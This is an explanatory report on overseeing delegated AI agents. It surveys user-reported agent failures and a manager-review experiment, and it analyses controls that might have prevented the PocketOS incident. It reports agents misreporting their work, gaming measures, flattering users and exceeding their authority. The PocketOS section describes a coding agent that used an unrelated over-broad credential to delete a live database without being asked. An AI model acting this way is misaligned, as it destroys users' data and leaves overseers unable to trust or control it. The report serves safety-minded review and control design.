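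These are large improvements, and the study is the closest thing so far to a test of a delegation framework. But the abstract doesn't give the number of participants or identify the comparison condition. The 0.74 could be the score of coders working alone, the model alone, or a cruder way of combining them, and the result would mean something different in each case. The thresholds also can't be used to check COMET's 0.8 and 0.9, because the two frameworks measure confidence differently.

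### What people report when agents misbehave

In narrow jobs like classifying photos and assigning codes, an AI can fail only by giving a wrong answer. An agent can also fail by doing the job in a way that nobody wanted. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities. They read posts until they had 120 that described such failures, leaving out cases where the agent wasn't capable of the task. They sorted these posts into categories, then had a language model search larger samples for categories they had missed, and ended up with 23 categories in seven groups.

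A classifier then found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts. In a check against human labels, it was right about 95% of the time when it reported a failure, but it missed about a third of them. The groups are below, with invented examples from the shop:

| Group | Share of failures | The refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Time and resources | 29.0% | Looks up the same order 60 times |
| Instructions and plans | 26.8% | Sends a refund after the clerk approved a replacement |
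| False accounts of its work | 17.3% | Reports a payment that it never made |
| Limits of its authority | 15.7% | Also cancels the customer's other orders |
| Social behaviour | 6.8% | Agrees with a clerk who has misread the policy |
| Exposed information | 2.5% | Sends one customer's address to another |
| Gaming the measure | 1.9% | Closes complaints early to shorten the queue |

Mittal and colleagues' categories allow a rough estimate of how often users had failed to specify the conduct they wanted, which the paper doesn't count directly. In 13.0% of the failures the agent broke an explicit instruction, and in another 11.5% it departed from a plan or an expected course of action. Most of the remaining three quarters involved behavior few people would think to forbid in advance, such as running for hours without progress or reporting work the agent hadn't done. A delegation record that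 lists only what the agent must not do will miss many of these failures.

The shares describe complaints on Reddit, mostly from programmers, and are a poor guide to how common each failure is. Mittal and colleagues therefore showed written scenarios to 73 experienced users of agents in July and August 2026, with each user considering five categories. How often users had experienced a failure was unrelated to how often it appeared on Reddit. It was also unrelated to what the same users could remember when asked at the start to describe a failure. Only 36 of the 73 gave a specific one. Of the 16 people who read about excessive flattery or apology, 13 had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted. A shop that asks its clerks "any problems with the agent?" will probably learn much less than one that goes through a list of possible failures.

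The most important result for review is that users expected more serious failures to be harder to notice. The correlation between seriousness and noticeability across the 23 categories was −0.61. Users rated bypassing a security control among the most serious failures, and taking a consequential action without asking as both serious and hard to notice. These ratings are opinions and don't measure how many failures people miss. But if they are right, a clerk who has caught many small mistakes has little reason to assume they would catch large ones.

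Mittal and colleagues also asked users what they would change after each failure. Rewriting the agent's instructions was the most common answer, making up 36% of the longer-term measures. Users who had only imagined a failure were more likely to suggest restricting the agent's permissions than users who had experienced one. Rewriting instructions is quick and may be enough to fix an agent that flatters its user.

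### Reviewing the work of an "AI employee"

Most of the frameworks assume that people who review an agent's work will do it properly. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, tested whether the agent's job title affects how well people review its work. They surveyed 1,261 managers in finance and human resources, and 23% said their organisation already listed AI agents on its organisation or workflow charts. They ran the main experiment about a week later, and their analysis covers 813 managers who completed it and passed an attention check.

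Each manager had 20 minutes to review five budget documents or job descriptions that contained deliberate errors. Managers in the same field reviewed the same documents, but the stated author varied. Some read that they had used an AI tool, some that the author was an AI employee called ALEX-3 who reported to them, and some that the author was a human employee called Alex.

Across the whole sample, the label made no significant difference to any of the main outcomes. The effects appeared only among managers whose organisations already had AI agents on their charts:

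| Outcome in that subgroup | "AI tool" | "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the review (F1) | 0.44 | About 0.37 |
| Asked for another review when this could cost them money | 50% | About 72% |
| Share of accountability they gave themselves | 51% | About 42% |
| Share they gave the AI system | 19% | About 27% |

Accuracy fell by about 16%. It didn't fall when the supposed author was a human employee, so the word "employee" alone doesn't explain the drop. The extra requests for review look like attempts to pass responsibility to someone else, and Wiles describes them that way in HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*. But some may have been sensible, because these managers had reviewed badly and the experiment paid managers for requesting another review when they had caught fewer than half of the errors.

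The subgroup result rests on only about 60 managers per label, if the 23% held among those who finished. Wiles and colleagues assigned the labels at random but couldn't assign managers to organisations, so something else about those organisations might explain the result, although they found no similar pattern for company size, industry or use of AI. The paper is also a preliminary draft. BCG's *How AI “Employees” Reshape Workplace Behavior* (2026) reports that managers who reviewed an "AI employee" caught 18% fewer errors, without limiting the result to the subgroup. Readers may well treat that version as authoritative because BCG's research institute took part in the study.

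The study raises a concern about adding an agent to a RACI chart. Giving the agent an R is accurate if it does the work, but listing it as "Alex" beside the clerks resembles the practice that the study linked to weaker review. Nobody has tested whether RACI charts have this effect. The shop could easily reduce the risk by heading the column "refund software" and putting the support manager's role underneath.

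Wiles recommends that every agent have a human owner who answers for its mistakes. That is good advice, but the experiment didn't test it. Every manager in the study was responsible for signing off the documents, whatever the label, but those in the subgroup felt less accountable when the author was an "AI employee". Wiles and colleagues cite older research in which people examined information more carefully when they expected others to evaluate their judgement. This suggests that an A on a chart will do little by itself, and that it might help if the finance manager asks the support manager every month to explain three of the agent's refunds.

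### The PocketOS deletion

On Friday, April 24, 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles bookings for car rental firms. The agent was part of Cursor, a programming tool, and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Aquino (2026), in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, interviewed the founder, Jeremy Crane. Together with Crane's own account, the interview gives the following sequence:

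1. The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when its login details failed to match.
2. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume, which nobody had asked it to do.
3. It found a credential in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the credential for a minor administrative job, but it allowed far more than that job required.
4. Railway, the company that hosted the data, accepted the credential and carried out the deletion immediately. The volume held the live database.
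5. The backups stored with the volume disappeared too.

The deletion took nine seconds. When customers arrived to collect cars on Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of who they were. The founder describes restoring a three-month-old backup and rebuilding later bookings from payment records, calendars and emails in Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, written that weekend. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that Railway then recovered the data, apparently in full. Accounts from the first few days that describe the data as permanently lost are therefore out of date.

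Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to limit what a credential like this one could do. Abdelwahab, replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that narrower credentials existed but concedes that the process for creating them didn't make the right choice obvious. Railway's website held deletions for 48 hours so that customers could undo them, but deletions requested by programs took effect immediately. Railway has since added the same delay for programs.

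PocketOS had given the agent written safety rules. When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, the agent said it had guessed this would affect only the test system, and listed the rules it had broken. Such explanations are unreliable, so the reply is weak evidence of what caused the deletion. Crane's conclusion that such rules are "advisory, not enforcing" is still fair.

In September, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *'I broke something'* that another coding agent had since deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds.

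### Which controls would have held

Each of the main frameworks contains something that bears on the PocketOS deletion. The last column considers what would have happened if PocketOS had adopted the control only as a written rule:

| Framework | Relevant control | As a written rule only |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | A person assigned to switch the system off | Too slow for a nine-second failure |
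| NIST's work on agent identity | Least privilege | No effect until someone narrows the credential |
| IEEE 7009 | Move to a safe state after a fault | Works only if the agent treats the login problem as a reason to stop |
| COMET | Critical tasks go to a person | Probably never triggered, since the assigned task was routine |
| HAIF | No unproven AI on high-consequence tasks | Probably never triggered, for the same reason |
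| AI Delegation Lifecycle | Agreed boundaries and a manual fallback | Doubtful, since the agent broke similar rules |
| DeepMind's framework | Stop or call a person before an irreversible step; narrow, temporary permissions | The first depends on the agent; the second needs software |
| Security Autonomy Matrix | A separate, lower level for deletions | Doubtful, unless software blocks the deletion |

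COMET and HAIF share a weakness here because both rate the task that a person hands over. A team would reasonably have rated this one as low-risk work on a test system, but the agent added the dangerous step itself. It would be better to assess what the agent could do with every credential it can reach, including those it isn't supposed to use. If the finance manager's password is in a shared folder, the shop's refund agent can use it to pay €5,000, whatever limit the delegation record gives.

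The Security Autonomy Matrix comes closer, because it rates deletion separately from the task and its guidance is to lower any level an organisation can't enforce. The narrow permissions in DeepMind's framework also cover the problem well. But someone at PocketOS would still have had to discover that the credential was too broad, and Crane says nobody there knew.

A RACI chart would have made no difference. Crane was the founder and was at the computer at the time, and so was already the obvious person to hold accountable. But Crane didn't know what the credential allowed and had no time to intervene, and so would have failed both of Kacianka and Pretschner's conditions for accountability.

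Three technical measures would probably have prevented the damage or made it trivial: a credential that worked only for its original job, a delay before deletion, and a backup that the same credential couldn't delete. None depends on the agent's judgement or a person's attention. The delay, which is a gate, would have given Crane 48 hours instead of nine seconds to stop the deletion.

One incident can't show how often written rules fail, because nobody writes about the times an agent obeys a rule and leaves a database alone. But a rule that usually works isn't enough for an action that could put the company out of business.

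### Longer tasks and the reviewer

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports that the horizon on its largely software-based tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

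A model fails half of the tasks at its time horizon, and someone has to check its work to find the failures. HAIF budgets 30–60% of the effort for checking work that a person reviews in full, or about 8 to 16 hours for a 27-hour task. METR could score its tasks because their answers were checkable, whereas a market report or a judgement about a damaged parcel may take longer to check and still leave doubt.

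Slow promotion rules also work less well when models change quickly. HAIF's route to its highest tier takes at least 32 weeks, and at METR's rate the time horizon of the best models would roughly quadruple in that time. A team that changes models along the way will have an error record that comes partly from models it no longer uses. It could start again at the lowest tier with each new model, but then it might never reach the top. Rerunning a fixed set of old cases on every new model seems a reasonable compromise, though it won't reveal new kinds of misconduct.

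The types of failure may be changing. In the Reddit posts, the share of complaints about ignored instructions and plans fell from about 31% to 21% over the 18 months, while complaints about wasted time and resources grew. Mittal and colleagues suggest that models have become better at following instructions and that users have responded by delegating larger tasks. If so, better models don't necessarily reduce the need for supervision.

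They may also check less. *Delegation and Verification under AI* models mathematically how workers choose how much to delegate and how much to verify. The worker has to do the checking, while the employer cares about the final result. Some workers in the model rationally delegate too much and check too little, even when the AI makes them more likely to succeed at the task. Very small differences in how well people can verify work lead to sharply different behaviour. In the shop, one clerk could open every photo while another, almost equally good at checking, opens none. The result is theoretical, but the shop can look for the pattern in its own review times.

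### What nobody has tested

No one seems to have published a comparison of teams that adopt a staged delegation framework with teams that don't, or a field trial of COMET, HAIF, the AI Delegation Lifecycle or DeepMind's framework. Kumar and Chakraborty tested a rule on one kind of task, which is useful but doesn't show whether a team would keep applying the rule in a busy month.

The experiments on people were also short. The photo workers spent about an hour on the task, and the managers had 20 minutes. Complacency and loss of skill develop over months, so these studies could easily underestimate both. People may also improve with practice, as they learn where a particular agent tends to fail.

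A proper trial would be difficult to run if it measured only serious incidents. Suppose one team in ten has a serious incident with an agent in six months, and a framework cuts this to one in twenty. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a trial would need about 435 teams with the framework and as many without it. Few researchers could recruit that many, and the agents would change before the trial ended.

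Planting errors would take far fewer resources. Researchers could assign some teams to HAIF and others to a one-page checklist with a named reviewer, add false claims to the agents' output every week, and count how many each team caught. They should also record the hours spent on review, and have everyone do the work without AI at the start and again after six months. The checklist group is important because any new procedure may make people more careful for a while. If that group did as well as the HAIF teams, the shop could skip the four ratings and the matrix.
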